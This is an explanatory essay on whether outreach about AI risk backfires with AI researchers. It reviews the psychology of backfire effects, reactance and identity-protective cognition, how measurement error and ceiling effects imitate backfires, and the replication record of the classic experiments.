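# Backfire effects, reactance and identity-protective cognition as explanations of failed outreach to AI researchers

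## Three explanations of failed outreach to AI researchers

Outreach to AI researchers means attempts to persuade the people who build machine learning systems (programs that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules) to take risks from AI seriously, or to act on them. The concern is mainly that developers might lose control of very capable systems, which at worst could lead to human extinction. Many researchers hear the arguments and reject them. Some of the people who do outreach say this is because advocates pushed so hard that they turned researchers against the message. The scientific support for this explanation comes from three ideas in the psychology of persuasion: the backfire effect, psychological reactance and identity-protective cognition.

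### What outreach asks for, and why some think it makes matters worse

The forms of outreach differ a good deal in what researchers are asked to do. In a technical paper, a talk or a one-to-one conversation, they are asked to consider an argument. In an open letter, they are asked to sign, and sometimes to do much more. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of their most advanced systems for at least six months. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), one of the pioneers of modern AI, asked researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work to resign. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, listed persuading researchers to stop advancing the technology as one option, along with negotiating with, paying or publicly rebuking those who remain unpersuaded.

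Some advocates worry about the more demanding forms of outreach. In a LessWrong discussion of a strategy like "get existing top AGI researchers to stop" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work), the safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagined an advocate telling a researcher that he is hastening the apocalypse and should quit, and the researcher telling the advocate to get lost. Byrnes called this "strongly counterproductive" because the researcher will then dismiss later, better arguments as something he has already heard and found stupid. He advised treating such researchers as future allies and winning them over with good teaching.

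This fear has affected what advocates were willing to say in public. In *What just happened?*, a retrospective essay on alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), the writer looks back with horror on having strongly downvoted another person's post, probably out of fear that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI.

Some arguments for restraint are not about persuasion. In an essay carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander compared the closeness of AI safety and AI development to a world where Greenpeace and Exxon attend the same parties. In Grace's summary of his reasoning, agitating for slower progress would betray developers whose friendship helps keep safety on the agenda in their laboratories. That could be true even if no developer ever changed their mind about risk. Alexander also feared that criticism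 would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, letting reckless ones reach advanced AI first. This worry assumes that criticism influences receptive people, which is close to the opposite of a backfire effect.

A change of strategy doesn't settle the psychological question either. One participant in the LessWrong discussion had argued for years against antagonizing the industry, on the grounds that its own experts would be the most credible witnesses to the danger. This person changed their mind because a median forecast for AGI had dropped from about 2040 to about 2030, and because they had begun to doubt that slowing research would become easier as AGI approached. Both are reasons to accept the drawbacks of antagonism, but they don't show how large those drawbacks are.

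### The causal claim

The backfire claim is that pressing AI researchers with arguments about risk made them more opposed to those arguments than they would otherwise have been. It is difficult to establish what they would otherwise have thought. An angry reply shows that a researcher disagrees, but he may have disagreed just as firmly the day before. Advocates also tend to argue with the people who disagree most visibly, so a record of their arguments will be full of opponents whatever effect the arguments had. And people who were quietly persuaded leave less evidence than people who posted angry replies.

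Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas report in *Views on AI Aren't Binary* that some of the most deeply felt criticism of the 2023 pause letter came from researchers who were themselves working to reduce AI's risks to society. These critics thought the letter gave speculative dangers too much attention. They may have thought so long before it appeared, in which case the letter revealed a disagreement about priorities rather than creating one.

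Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, put the missing comparison into symbols. Adapted to a single message about AI risk, the idea is that each researcher *i* has two possible attitudes at the moment of measurement: *Y*ᵢ(message), the concern she would express after receiving the message, and *Y*ᵢ(control), the concern she would express without it. The effect of the message on her is the difference:

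τᵢ = *Y*ᵢ(message) − *Y*ᵢ(control)

If τᵢ is below zero, the message backfired on her. But nobody can observe τᵢ, because she either received the message or did not. An experimenter can instead randomly assign many people to receive the message or not, and compare the two groups' averages. The group that does not receive it is the control group, and the difference between the averages estimates the treatment effect.

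In an invented example, an experimenter asks 200 researchers to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agree that their field should worry about catastrophic risks. In January, both halves of the sample average 3.0. One half then hears a forceful case for concern. By June, after several months of alarming news, that half averages 3.1 and the control half averages 3.4. The treatment effect is 3.1 − 3.4 = −0.3, so the message backfired, because the audience would have moved further without it. The advocate sees only that the audience moved up by 0.1 and counts this as a small success. If the control half had instead dropped to 2.8 and the audience to 2.9, the message would have helped a little, even though the audience's average concern would have fallen since January.

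Studies use different scales, so researchers often divide the treatment effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 1.2 points, the standardized effect size here is −0.3 / 1.2 = −0.25. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With normally distributed answers, an effect of −0.25 puts the average member of the audience below about 60% of the control group. Even with 100 people in each half, the margin of error is about 0.33 points either way, so chance alone could produce a 0.3-point gap.

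An average can also hide people who moved in opposite directions. Guess and Coppock point out that the resulting test is lopsided. A clearly negative average proves that the message backfired on at least some people, while a positive average cannot prove that it backfired on nobody. Their partial remedy is to look separately at those who opposed the message beforehand, where most theories expect the trouble to be. (Their own three experiments, on members of the public, found no backfire in those groups.)

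At least one study has applied this kind of design to AI experts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or professional experience in machine learning. Each was randomly assigned one of four readings. Three warned about advanced technology: a piece by the AI textbook author Stuart Russell, an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a magazine article about AI that did not mention AGI or extinction, served as the baseline. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. This is the right comparison, but with at most about 28 people per reading, the difference between two groups' final ratings has a margin of error of roughly half a standard deviation. Using the earlier ratings would narrow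 that margin, though perhaps not enough to detect a modest backfire.

### Four different failures

People use "the outreach failed" for at least four outcomes, and only one of them is a backfire.

**No movement** means that researchers end up with the views they would have held without the outreach, a treatment effect of zero. This outcome is not evidence that a softer approach would have done better, since the argument may have been weak or the researcher may have had a good answer to it.

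**Outreach can move researchers less than advocates hoped.** It has a positive but small effect, or it changes opinions but not behavior. For example, a researcher might agree that the problem is real but keep working on the same project. An advocate who wanted the researcher to resign would see this as a failure, even though the message worked by the measure above.

In **movement away**, researchers become less concerned than the control group. This is the backfire effect in the strict sense, and it is the only one of the four outcomes that fits the causal claim as stated.

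**Unchanged belief with anger at the messenger.** The researcher's estimate of the risk does not change, but her opinion of the people warning about it falls. She may decide that they are incompetent, dishonest or seeking attention. Psychologists call this response source derogation. A survey with questions only about risk would not detect it.

Byrnes's story belongs mostly under the last heading, because he says that the insulted researcher will listen less next time, not that the researcher now thinks AI is safer. This would still damage outreach, but an experiment with only one message would miss it. To detect it, an experimenter would have to insult some researchers and leave others alone, then give everyone the same good argument some weeks later and see whether the insulted group responds less to it.

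Small harms of this sort could add up. Another participant in the same discussion argued that the name "Effective Altruism", the movement that much AI safety work grew out of, insults outsiders by implying that their altruism is ineffective, and that making every AI researcher even slightly more defensive would matter enormously. The argument is sound if the name has this effect, but the participant gave no measurement of it.

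### Motivated reasoning

Two of the three mechanisms rest on the older idea of motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, gave the account that later work builds on. She distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Both affect which memories, rules and strategies people bring to a problem. For instance, someone who wants to believe she will do well at university may recall past successes more readily than failures and build a theory about why her personality suits academic life. She doesn't notice that she would have recalled different things if she had a different goal.

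Kunda's theory of motivated reasoning holds that people cannot believe whatever they like, a limit that popular versions tend to omit. People try to build a case that would convince a dispassionate observer, and if they can't, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. The theory therefore predicts resistance where the evidence leaves room for doubt, and less resistance as the evidence gets stronger. It does not by itself predict that a good argument will make anyone less likely to accept its conclusion.

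Bengio's account of his own past fits this well. He writes that for years he minimized colleagues' warnings, "believing what I needed to believe" in order to keep doing work he loved. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find the fixes. After ChatGPT came out, he could no longer do this. His account deserves some caution because it relies on his memory of his own motives and comes from a letter meant to persuade. If taken at face value, it shows that the warnings did not persuade him. He doesn't say that they made him more hostile, and he now wonders whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened earlier.

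Kunda took seriously a 1970s objection to the idea of motivated reasoning, that apparently self-serving conclusions need no motive because they may simply look more plausible given what the person already believes. A researcher who has watched many systems fall short of what was promised has grounds for doubting a claim that the next one will be dangerously capable. Guess and Coppock note that even a real backfire can arise from ordinary Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, if people differ in how they read the same evidence. If a researcher assumes that advocates lead with their best argument, and the argument she hears is poor, she may reasonably conclude that the case is weaker than she had thought, even if her pride plays no part.

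### The three mechanisms

A backfire effect is strictly a result, the movement away described above, and any of the processes in the table could produce it. But people also use the term as an explanation, usually meaning a kind of counterarguing in which someone whose belief is challenged searches for reasons to keep it and finds more than they started with. Psychological reactance is the aroused state, measured as anger and counterarguing, that follows a perceived threat to one's freedom to choose. It motivates people to regain that freedom, whatever the topic. Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning that serves to keep one's standing in a group whose members share a belief.

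| Mechanism | Trigger | What happens in the mind | What should be observed | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backfire effect, through counterarguing | Evidence or argument against a belief the person holds | A search for counterarguments leaves the person with more support for the old view | Less concern than in the control group, even after a polite message, and most of all among firm opponents | Evidence too strong to argue away; a wish to be accurate, present before the message arrives |
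| Psychological reactance | A command, a "must", or any other sign that someone is taking a choice away | Anger, counterarguing and a wish to reassert the freedom | More anger and less agreement after a command than after the same evidence without one | Wording that leaves the choice open |
| Identity-protective cognition | A conclusion that would cost the person standing in a valued group | The person credits evidence that suits the group and finds fault with the rest | Resistance that follows group membership and grows with what the group has at stake | A respected messenger from inside the group, or a way to accept the point without losing standing |

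The three explanations imply different remedies. If the problem is counterarguing, better evidence might help, but politeness will not help much. If it is reactance, the remedy is to change the wording, which is easy. Identity protection is harder to deal with, because even a courteous message may imply that the researcher's life's work is dangerous. Commenters touched on this last point under *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, a 2026 post on how efforts to raise awareness of AI risk might stir up enmity between groups and so lead to conflict and catastrophe. One said that calling researchers evil repels them. Another distinguished saying that people are doing a bad thing from saying that they are bad people, since the accused may accept the label and act accordingly. Others replied that people who might destroy the world really are enemies, and that nobody will believe a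 warning from someone too polite to say so. Both sides made plausible psychological claims, but the thread contains no data.

### One argument in three versions

A thought experiment helps distinguish the mechanisms. A researcher who trains large language models, the systems behind chatbots, at a company receives a two-page argument that developers cannot yet verify how a more capable model will behave once people stop checking its work. The argument has several versions, which use the same evidence and differ only in framing.

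- **Civil evidence.** The text presents the findings, admits what is uncertain and asks what she makes of them.
- **Command.** The same text adds that she must stop training larger models now, and that no reasonable person could disagree.
- **Accusation.** The same text adds that people in her profession know the danger and are gambling with everyone's lives for money and prestige.

A randomly chosen control group of researchers like her receives an unrelated article instead. If counterarguing moves readers away from a message's conclusion, all three versions, including the civil one, should leave their readers less concerned than the control group. Reactance predicts resistance mainly to the command. Identity-protective cognition predicts the most resistance to the accusation, and possibly some to the civil version as well, if the conclusion alone threatens the profession.

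Outside an experiment, the versions are rarely so distinct. An accusation usually carries a demand, and a researcher who feels insulted may also feel ordered about. Field's readings differed in author, argument and style, so a difference in responses to two of them could not be attributed to any one of these. The imaginary experiment would also need to measure more than belief. Each researcher would report how likely she thinks a catastrophe is, how angry the text made her and what she thinks of its author. She would then be offered a second article on the same subject to see whether she opens it.

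## What a backfire effect is and how measurement error imitates it

Social scientists described messages that moved people's opinions in the opposite direction from the one intended long before anyone called this a backfire effect. Guess and Coppock trace the idea to Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet's 1944 study of voters, which mentions in passing "several boomerangs" among people who resented what they read or heard. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions change, lists two later names, "contrast effect" and "boomerang effect", and Guess and Coppock use "backlash". The names refer to the same outcome, but studies detect it in different ways, and some methods produce false signs of a backfire.

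### The formal definition

The treatment effect defined earlier, *Y*ᵢ(message) − *Y*ᵢ(control), covers a message in favor of a position, which backfires on a person if the effect is below zero. Guess and Coppock's full definition adds information against the position, with its own effect:

τᵢ,neg = *Y*ᵢ(neg) − *Y*ᵢ(control)

Here *Y*ᵢ(neg) is the attitude she would express after that information, and the information backfires on her if τᵢ,neg is above zero. For example, if the position is that AI poses serious risks, a skeptic's lecture backfires when it leaves a listener more worried about AI than she would have been without it.

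Experimenters can test for this only with averages. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) tested warning Americans about false election rumors. A backfire would have appeared as a harmful average effect among Republicans, who initially believed the rumors most, but the effects were in the intended direction in every partisan group.

A good average still leaves room for individuals who went the other way. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, worked out how much room, for outcomes with only two values. Suppose 50% of a control group would sign a statement on AI risk, and 60% of a group that heard an argument would. The argument may have won over 10% of people and put off nobody. It may also have won over 50% and put off 40%. Even an experiment with unlimited participants would give the same two percentages in both cases. If *p*₀ is the share who sign without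 the argument and *p*₁ the share who sign after it, the share whom the argument put off lies between

max(*p*₀ − *p*₁, 0) and min(*p*₀, 1 − *p*₁)

If the share of people signing had instead dropped from 50% to 40%, the argument would have had to put off at least 10% of people. Knowing people's earlier opinions narrows the range of how many it could have put off. Suppose half the sample opposed the statement beforehand, and the argument raised signing among them from 10% to 30%, while signing among supporters stayed at 90%. The totals are still 50% and 60%, but the argument can have put off at most 10% of the sample, rather than 40%. Experimenters would therefore learn more about its effect on researchers by asking for their views before presenting the argument.

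### Outcomes that resemble a backfire

Attitude polarization means that people who disagree move further apart, or hold their views more strongly, after seeing the same or opposing arguments. A backfire among opponents can cause it, but so can a message that persuades everyone and moves supporters more than opponents. In Guess and Coppock's experiment on capital punishment, participants read two invented research reports about the death penalty's effect on crime. Reading two reports that it reduces crime, rather than two that it increases crime, raised support for the penalty by an estimated 0.68 points on a seven-point scale among people who already favored it, and by 0.22 points among people who opposed it. The gap between the groups widened by almost half a point, although both moved in the direction of the evidence. A talk on AI risk could divide a department in the same way if it persuaded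 sympathetic listeners a lot and skeptics only slightly.

For the same reason, a wider spread of opinion is weak evidence of a backfire. In Guess and Coppock's minimum-wage experiment, one pairing of a video for a higher wage with a video against it left opinions more spread out than neutral videos did. They point out that this could happen if everyone responded in the expected direction but some people responded more strongly than others.

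Belief perseverance is the tendency to keep a belief after losing the evidence for it. A researcher might dismiss AI risk because he thinks language models cannot plan, then see convincing evidence that they can, and still dismiss the risk as firmly as before. The treatment effect on him is zero rather than negative.

In the continued influence effect, people keep using false information in their reasoning after a credible correction, sometimes even when they remember the correction. For example, a researcher might accept that the 2023 pause letter did not ask for all AI research to stop, and still judge its signatories as if it had. In belief regression, people accept a correction and then drift back toward their old view over the following weeks. In both cases the correction moves people in the right direction, but not far enough or not for long. *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson,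 DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) distinguishes these effects from each other and from a backfire. It reserves "backfire" for cases where belief in the false claim ends up higher than it was before the correction, or higher than in a group that saw no correction.

### The worldview and familiarity versions

Most backfire research is about corrections of false claims. One of the two theories of why corrections might fail is the worldview theory, in which a correction challenges a person's belief system and the person defends it, perhaps by thinking up counterarguments. Supporters of this theory expect the effect mainly when the topic matters to the person or the belief is strong. The best-known evidence is Nyhan and Reifler's 2010 study of political misperceptions, but Wood and Porter's much larger experiments failed to reproduce its result. *Opinion dynamics* adds that experimenters have tested whether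 people move away from a source because they dislike it or because its opinion is far from their own, and have not found a reliable effect of either.

In the familiarity version of the backfire effect, denying that apricot seeds cure cancer makes the idea more familiar, and so more believable. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, found weak signs of this in the first of three experiments and none in the other two. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, failed to reproduce an earlier result about vaccines. The familiarity version also hardly bears on outreach, because advocates repeat claims they want researchers to believe, so familiarity would help them.

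### How random error produces false backfires

Asking people's opinions before and after a message and counting those who moved the wrong way can overcount backfires, because answers also change for reasons unrelated to the message. Someone torn between 6 and 7 on a rating scale may choose 6 on Monday and 7 on Thursday.

Suppose a message lowers everyone's belief in a claim by exactly 1 point on a scale from 0 to 10. Random error gives the measured changes a standard deviation of 2 points around that true change. A person's belief appears to rise if the error adds more than 1 point, which is half a standard deviation. With normally distributed errors, the probability is

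P(*Z* > 0.5) ≈ 0.31

so about 31% of people appear to have moved the wrong way, although nobody has.

A control group reveals the mistake, because with the same error and no message, half the people would appear to rise. The message has therefore cut the share from 50% to 31%. Counting only rises of at least 2 points reduces the shares to about 16% without the message and 7% with it, so some false backfires remain in both groups.

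The amount of error depends on test-retest reliability, *r*, which is how closely people's answers agree when they are asked the same question twice and nothing has changed. If answers have a standard deviation of *s*, the changes between the first and second answers have a standard deviation of *s*√(2(1 − *r*)). With *s* = 3, the example implies a reliability of about .78. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer cite .70 as the usual minimum for a single question, so the 31% comes from a fairly good measure. At a reliability of .40, the figure would be 38%.

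The vaccine study by Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson contains a real case. Some of its 380 participants saw infographics comparing the risks of diseases with the risks of vaccines, and 19% of them expressed more concern about vaccines immediately afterward than before. So did 20% of the control group, which had read about avoiding medical errors, and 5% of those who read a list of vaccine myths with the facts beside them.

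Some researchers still count individual movements as backfires. Müller and Holzinger (2026), in *When Truth Misleads*, divided 45 people among ordinary fact-checks, fact-checks adapted to each person's attitude toward institutions, and a control condition. They report backfire rates of 39.3% for the ordinary fact-checks and 13.6% for the adapted ones. Their abstract gives no rate for the control group, without which readers can't judge how much of the 39.3% is measurement error. They also found that beliefs moved away from the truth on average after ordinary fact-checks, but the sample is very small. The fact-checks did worst among people who trusted institutions most, the opposite of what the worldview version of the backfire effect predicts. If those people started closest to the truth, they had more room to move away from it than toward it.

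Measurement error also shifts the answers of people who begin at an extreme in a predictable direction. Their first answer was extreme partly by chance, so their second tends to be closer to the average, a pattern called regression to the mean. If the average is 5 and reliability is .40, people who first answer 9 will average about 5 + .40 × 4 = 6.6 the second time. Using simulated data, Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer showed that an unreliable question produces false backfires mainly among people who believed the false claim least at the start.

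Because of regression to the mean, the researchers who first sounded most worried about AI would tend to sound less worried later, even if nobody had spoken to them. The firmest skeptics would tend to sound a little less skeptical. This could make a message seem to backfire on sympathizers, but it would hide a backfire on the firmest skeptics.

### Testing the role of reliability

*The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) tested how far unreliable questions account for apparent backfires. In two nearly identical experiments, American crowdworkers rated their belief in a mix of 21 false and 21 true claims from 0 to 10. Some of the false claims were important and familiar, such as that the gender pay gap comes from employers paying women less for the same job. Others were obscure, such as that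 the British spread Marmite is mainly meat. The team adapted the important claims from Wood and Porter because those seemed most likely to provoke worldview backfires.

After rating a false claim, people in the correction group read that it was false, with a short explanation that cited a reputable source. People in the control group only rated the claims. Three weeks later, everyone rated the claims again. Comparing the control group's two sets of ratings showed how often belief rises without a correction and how reliable each question was.

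The corrections worked. After three weeks, the correction group's belief in the false claims was more than one standard deviation below the control group's first ratings. To see changes that the averages could hide, the team calculated for each claim the percentage of people whose belief had risen by at least 2 points. They ignored 1-point rises because someone whose real opinion is 7.5 might round down one day and up the next.

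| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed both sessions | 388 | 532 |
| How people entered the two groups | The team ran the groups at different times | Random assignment |
| Belief rose by 2 points or more after a correction | 12.65% | 14.05% |
| Belief rose by 2 points or more without a correction | 24.03% | 24.82% |
| Correlation between a claim's backfire rate and its reliability | −.61 | −.73 |

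(The paper's sentence on the second experiment attaches 14.05% and 24.82% to the wrong groups, but its own statistical test shows that the control group's rate was higher.)

No claim had a significantly higher rate in the correction group than in the control group. However, the control group's ratings rose slightly, probably because people find a claim more believable the second time they see it, and this makes the corrections look better. The team therefore also compared the correction group's final ratings with the control group's first ones. Only the Marmite claim in the second experiment was rated higher after correction, and the difference was no longer significant once the team allowed for testing 21 claims.

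Within the correction groups, backfire rates ranged from about 3% for some claims to 34% for others. The correlations in the table mean that less reliable questions produced more apparent backfires, and that reliability accounted for 37% of the variation between claims in the first experiment and 53% in the second. Reliability was estimated from the control group, so the same people's erratic answers could not have produced both the reliability estimates and the backfire rates. Corrections did not backfire more often for claims that participants considered important or strongly believed, and in the second experiment they backfired less often for strongly believed claims.

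A correlation across 21 claims does not prove that every rise in belief was measurement error. Answers may also be unreliable because people have no settled opinion, and the experiments could not separate this from faulty measurement. A researcher who has never thought about the probability that AI causes human extinction might give different numbers a month apart for the same reason. The participants were members of the public whose careers did not depend on the claims, so the experiments are better evidence about measuring backfires than about how experts react to a threat to their field.

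The team's 2020 review had already linked reported backfires to how outcomes were measured. It covered 31 studies with 72 outcome measures, half of which consisted of a single question. The studies reported backfires on 37% of the single-question measures and 8% of the measures with several questions. Using several questions helps because their errors partly cancel out. Four equally good questions with a reliability of .50 each have a combined reliability of .80, if their errors are independent. But an average can hide a real backfire on one of the questions. After Horne and colleagues measured vaccine attitudes with a five-question scale, another group analyzed the questions separately, arguing that they measured different things.

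### Ceiling effects

Measurement can also hide real hardening through a ceiling effect, which occurs when people start at the top of a scale. If a researcher says before a debate that he rejects warnings about AI "completely", his answer afterward cannot show that he has become more opposed.

This can even reverse the sign of a result. Suppose 100 skeptical researchers rate their opposition from 0 to 10, and 60 of them already answer 10. A message increases opposition among those 60 by what would be 1 point each if the scale went higher, and reduces it by half a point each among the other 40. Average opposition has risen by 0.4 points, so the message has backfired. But the survey records only the drop among the 40, which is an average fall of 0.2 points, so the message appears to have helped. Experimenters can reduce the problem by using scales with more room at the ends.

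The 2022 experiments by Swire-Thompson and colleagues have this limitation too. They counted a rise from 8 to 10 the same as any larger rise, partly to reduce ceiling effects. But a participant who began at 9 or 10 could not rise by 2 points, and the worldview version expects backfires mainly among such firm believers. The comparison between the groups was still fair because both used the same scale, but the finding that strongly believed claims did not backfire more often is weaker evidence than it seems, since belief in them had less room to rise.

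The same kind of limit at the bottom of a scale can exaggerate a backfire. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, gave people news reports with denials from sources they had reason to distrust, such as a city spokesperson saying that a stadium had not caused a budget deficit. When participants answered in their own words, they relied more on the denied explanation after reading such a denial than after reading a report without one. Ratings from the same participants showed no backfire. Without the denial, people rarely mentioned the explanation, so the score for written answers had little room to fall. This limit may not fully explain the result, because more trustworthy denials produced no significant rise under the same limit.

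### "I argued with him and he dug in"

An advocate who says this has compared two impressions of one person, and neither is a reliable measurement. The first may have been a mild remark over coffee. The second came during an argument, when he was defending himself and may have overstated his view. The advocate also has no control group, so she can't know how he would have sounded that day if they had talked about something else.

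Suppose she argues with ten researchers, and her argument makes each of them 1 point more concerned, with the same random error as in the earlier example. About three will seem less concerned than before. The chance that at least one will seem less concerned is over 97%, and the chance that at least one will seem to drop by 2 points or more is about 50%. She could easily conclude that her argument had backfired on someone, although it made all ten more concerned.

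Asking people directly whether their views have hardened does not solve the problem of measurement error. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found that some participants reported more commitment to their original position after a chatbot argued from values opposed to theirs, and it calls this a backfire. These reports would support that reading only if they were more common than among similar people whose chatbot had not opposed them.

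The ceiling problem makes the opposite story, "I argued with him and nothing changed", just as hard to interpret. A researcher who had already called the whole subject nonsense could hardly sound more opposed, but he may have become more certain or less willing to read the next paper. Finding out would require asking him several questions in private some weeks later, and asking the same questions of similar researchers with whom nobody had argued.

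## Backfire experiments and their failed replications

The experiments that made the backfire effect famous used small groups, mostly of students. Later experiments with thousands of participants and proper control groups have mostly failed to find it. They also suggest other reasons why good arguments often seem to have no effect.

### The death penalty study

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) tested how people who disagree respond to the same mixed evidence. They chose 48 Stanford undergraduates with strong, consistent views on the death penalty, half for it and half against. The students read the result of an invented study on whether the death penalty deters murder, and rated from −8 to 8 how far it had changed their views. They then read about the study's methods, critics' objections and the replies to them, and rated the change again. They repeated these steps with a second invented study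 that had the opposite result.

The students rated whichever study agreed with them more highly, a tendency called biased assimilation. Supporters of the death penalty gave the study that found deterrence an average of 1.5 for quality and the other study −1.6. Opponents gave the first study −2.1 and the second −0.3. The same evidence also apparently drove the two sides further apart. By the end, supporters reported having moved 1.5 points further in favor of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it.

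At first, after reading only the results, both groups reported moving toward whatever the study had found. Opponents, for example, reported moving 0.4 points toward the death penalty after learning of the study in its favor. They then read the methods and criticisms, and reported moving 0.9 points the other way. The experimenters had supplied these criticisms, so the opponents did not need to think of objections themselves.

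A more serious problem is that Lord and colleagues asked students to judge how their own opinions had changed instead of measuring those opinions before and after. Someone who has just found fault with an unwelcome study may feel more certain and still give the same answer as before. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) used both methods in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*. People again reported that their views on capital punishment had hardened, but measurements before and after showed no polarization. The people who reported hardening also didn't write especially strong essays on the subject afterward.

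Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that some people, but not many, moved from a moderate position to an extreme one after reading mixed evidence. They distinguished this from moving from neutral to moderate, which they thought was better described as forming an opinion. They also suspected that thinking about the topic mattered more than the new evidence. An AI researcher who has never considered catastrophic risk might become mildly skeptical when a colleague first raises it. The colleague would see the researcher turning against the argument, though any conversation on the subject might have had the same result.

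The 1979 study also had no control group. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated it online with 118 people, using the original wording, and the self-reported shifts were even larger. Supporters reported moving 2.6 points in favor of the death penalty, and opponents 3.1 points against it. But these 118 people were one of six groups in a larger experiment, and the other groups read different combinations of studies. Comparing the groups showed that both supporters and opponents had moved in the direction of the evidence they read. The original self-reports can therefore be reproduced, but they do not show that the evidence made anyone's opinion more extreme.

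### Heated arguments and knowledgeable students

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, accepted the criticism of self-reports but still expected polarization. They thought other researchers had missed it because they used arguments too dull to arouse strong feelings and measured opinion with a single question, which left committed people little room to register a more extreme view. Taber and Lodge took their arguments from interest groups and political parties, and measured attitudes with six questions before and after participants read them.

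Two experiments, with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University, covered gun control and affirmative action. In one task, students chose eight of 16 hidden arguments to read, knowing only which organization each came from. In another, they rated the strength of four arguments on each side. Despite repeated instructions to be fair, they gave higher ratings to arguments they agreed with, put more effort into attacking the rest and, when they could choose, preferred sources on their own side. Their attitudes also became more extreme, especially among those who felt strongly or knew a lot about politics.

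The finding about knowledge may apply to AI researchers, who know more than almost anyone about AI systems and can easily produce objections. But it isn't evidence of a backfire in the strict sense, because Taber and Lodge did not assign some students to read only opposing arguments and others to read nothing on the subject.

### Weapons in Iraq

*When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) made the right comparison, between people who read a correction and people who did not. In the fall of 2005, 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news report of a speech by President George W. Bush that could have left the impression that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the US invasion. For a randomly chosen part of the sample, the report also described an official finding that Iraq had had no stockpiles and no active weapons program. All the students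 then rated how much they agreed with a statement that Iraq had had such weapons.

The correction made no difference on average. But among the 33 students to the right of center, 64% of those who read it agreed with the statement, compared with 32% of those who didn't. Among everyone else, agreement was 13% with the correction and 22% without it.

The percentages for conservatives come from only 33 students, and the rounded figures are possible only if either 11 or 14 of them read the correction. The jump from 32% to 64% therefore amounts to about four more students agreeing than the control group's rate would predict. Sainani and Nuzzo, two statisticians who host the podcast *Normal Curves*, reanalyzed the original data and found that most of the effect came from students who described themselves simply as "conservative", five in each group. All four "very conservative" students had been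 assigned to the control group by chance. Because the students gave their opinion only once, nobody can check whether the conservatives who read the correction already believed in the weapons more firmly than those who didn't.

In the spring of 2006, Nyhan and Reifler tried again with 197 students, and this time the correction made conservatives less likely, rather than more likely, to believe that Iraq had had the weapons. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that conservatives now cared less about the war, or had followed the Bush administration in finding other reasons to support it. The question was also simpler than in 2005, when students had to agree or disagree with a single long sentence stating that Iraq had had a weapons program, large stockpiles and the ability to produce weapons, and that Saddam Hussein had hidden or destroyed the weapons just before US troops arrived.

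One of the same students' tests on other topics did produce a backfire. After a correction of the claim that Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue, 67% of conservatives agreed with it, compared with 36% of those who saw no correction. A correction of the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research worked on centrists and conservatives but not on liberals. A fifth experiment, on a claim about the war in Afghanistan, found nothing of interest. The effect had appeared in two of the five experiments. It did not depend on whether the article seemed to come from the *New York Times* or Fox News, though the only sign of the source was a name at the top of the page.

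### Larger tests

Vaccine research found a different kind of backfire. *Does Correcting Myths about the Flu Vaccine Work?* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2015) used a national survey to test a correction of the myth that the flu vaccine can cause flu. The correction reduced belief in the myth, but people who were very worried about side effects became less willing to get vaccinated. If this were common, outreach could convince a researcher of a fact about AI and make them less willing to act on it. But *The limitations of the backfire effect* (Haglin, 2017) repeated the flu vaccine study and found no backfire.

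The largest test came from Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*. Over five experiments, they gave more than 10,100 people corrections on 52 polarized issues, the kind on which the theory predicts backfire. None of the corrections reliably backfired. They told Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, that they had expected to find backfires among both liberals and conservatives, and had looked for the most controversial politicians and statements they could find. People accepted corrections of the other side more readily, but they usually moved at least partway toward the facts even when their own side was wrong.

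In an early version of the study, with 8,100 people and 36 issues, Wood and Porter found one backfire, on the weapons in Iraq. It appeared when they asked a convoluted question and disappeared when they asked a simpler one. Nyhan and Reifler's effect had also disappeared when they simplified their question, although other things had changed by then. Both results suggest that part of the original finding came from the wording of the question, a measurement problem that can create false backfires.

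Outreach usually involves arguments about what might happen and what people should do, so the three experiments by Guess and Coppock resemble it more closely than corrections of fact do. In the gun control experiment, run about ten days after the June 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans saw graphs from an invented academic article. In the minimum wage experiment, 1,170 people recruited online watched persuasive videos. The death penalty experiment used updated versions of the 1979 materials with 683 people who had clear views for or against it. The table shows how each side responded.

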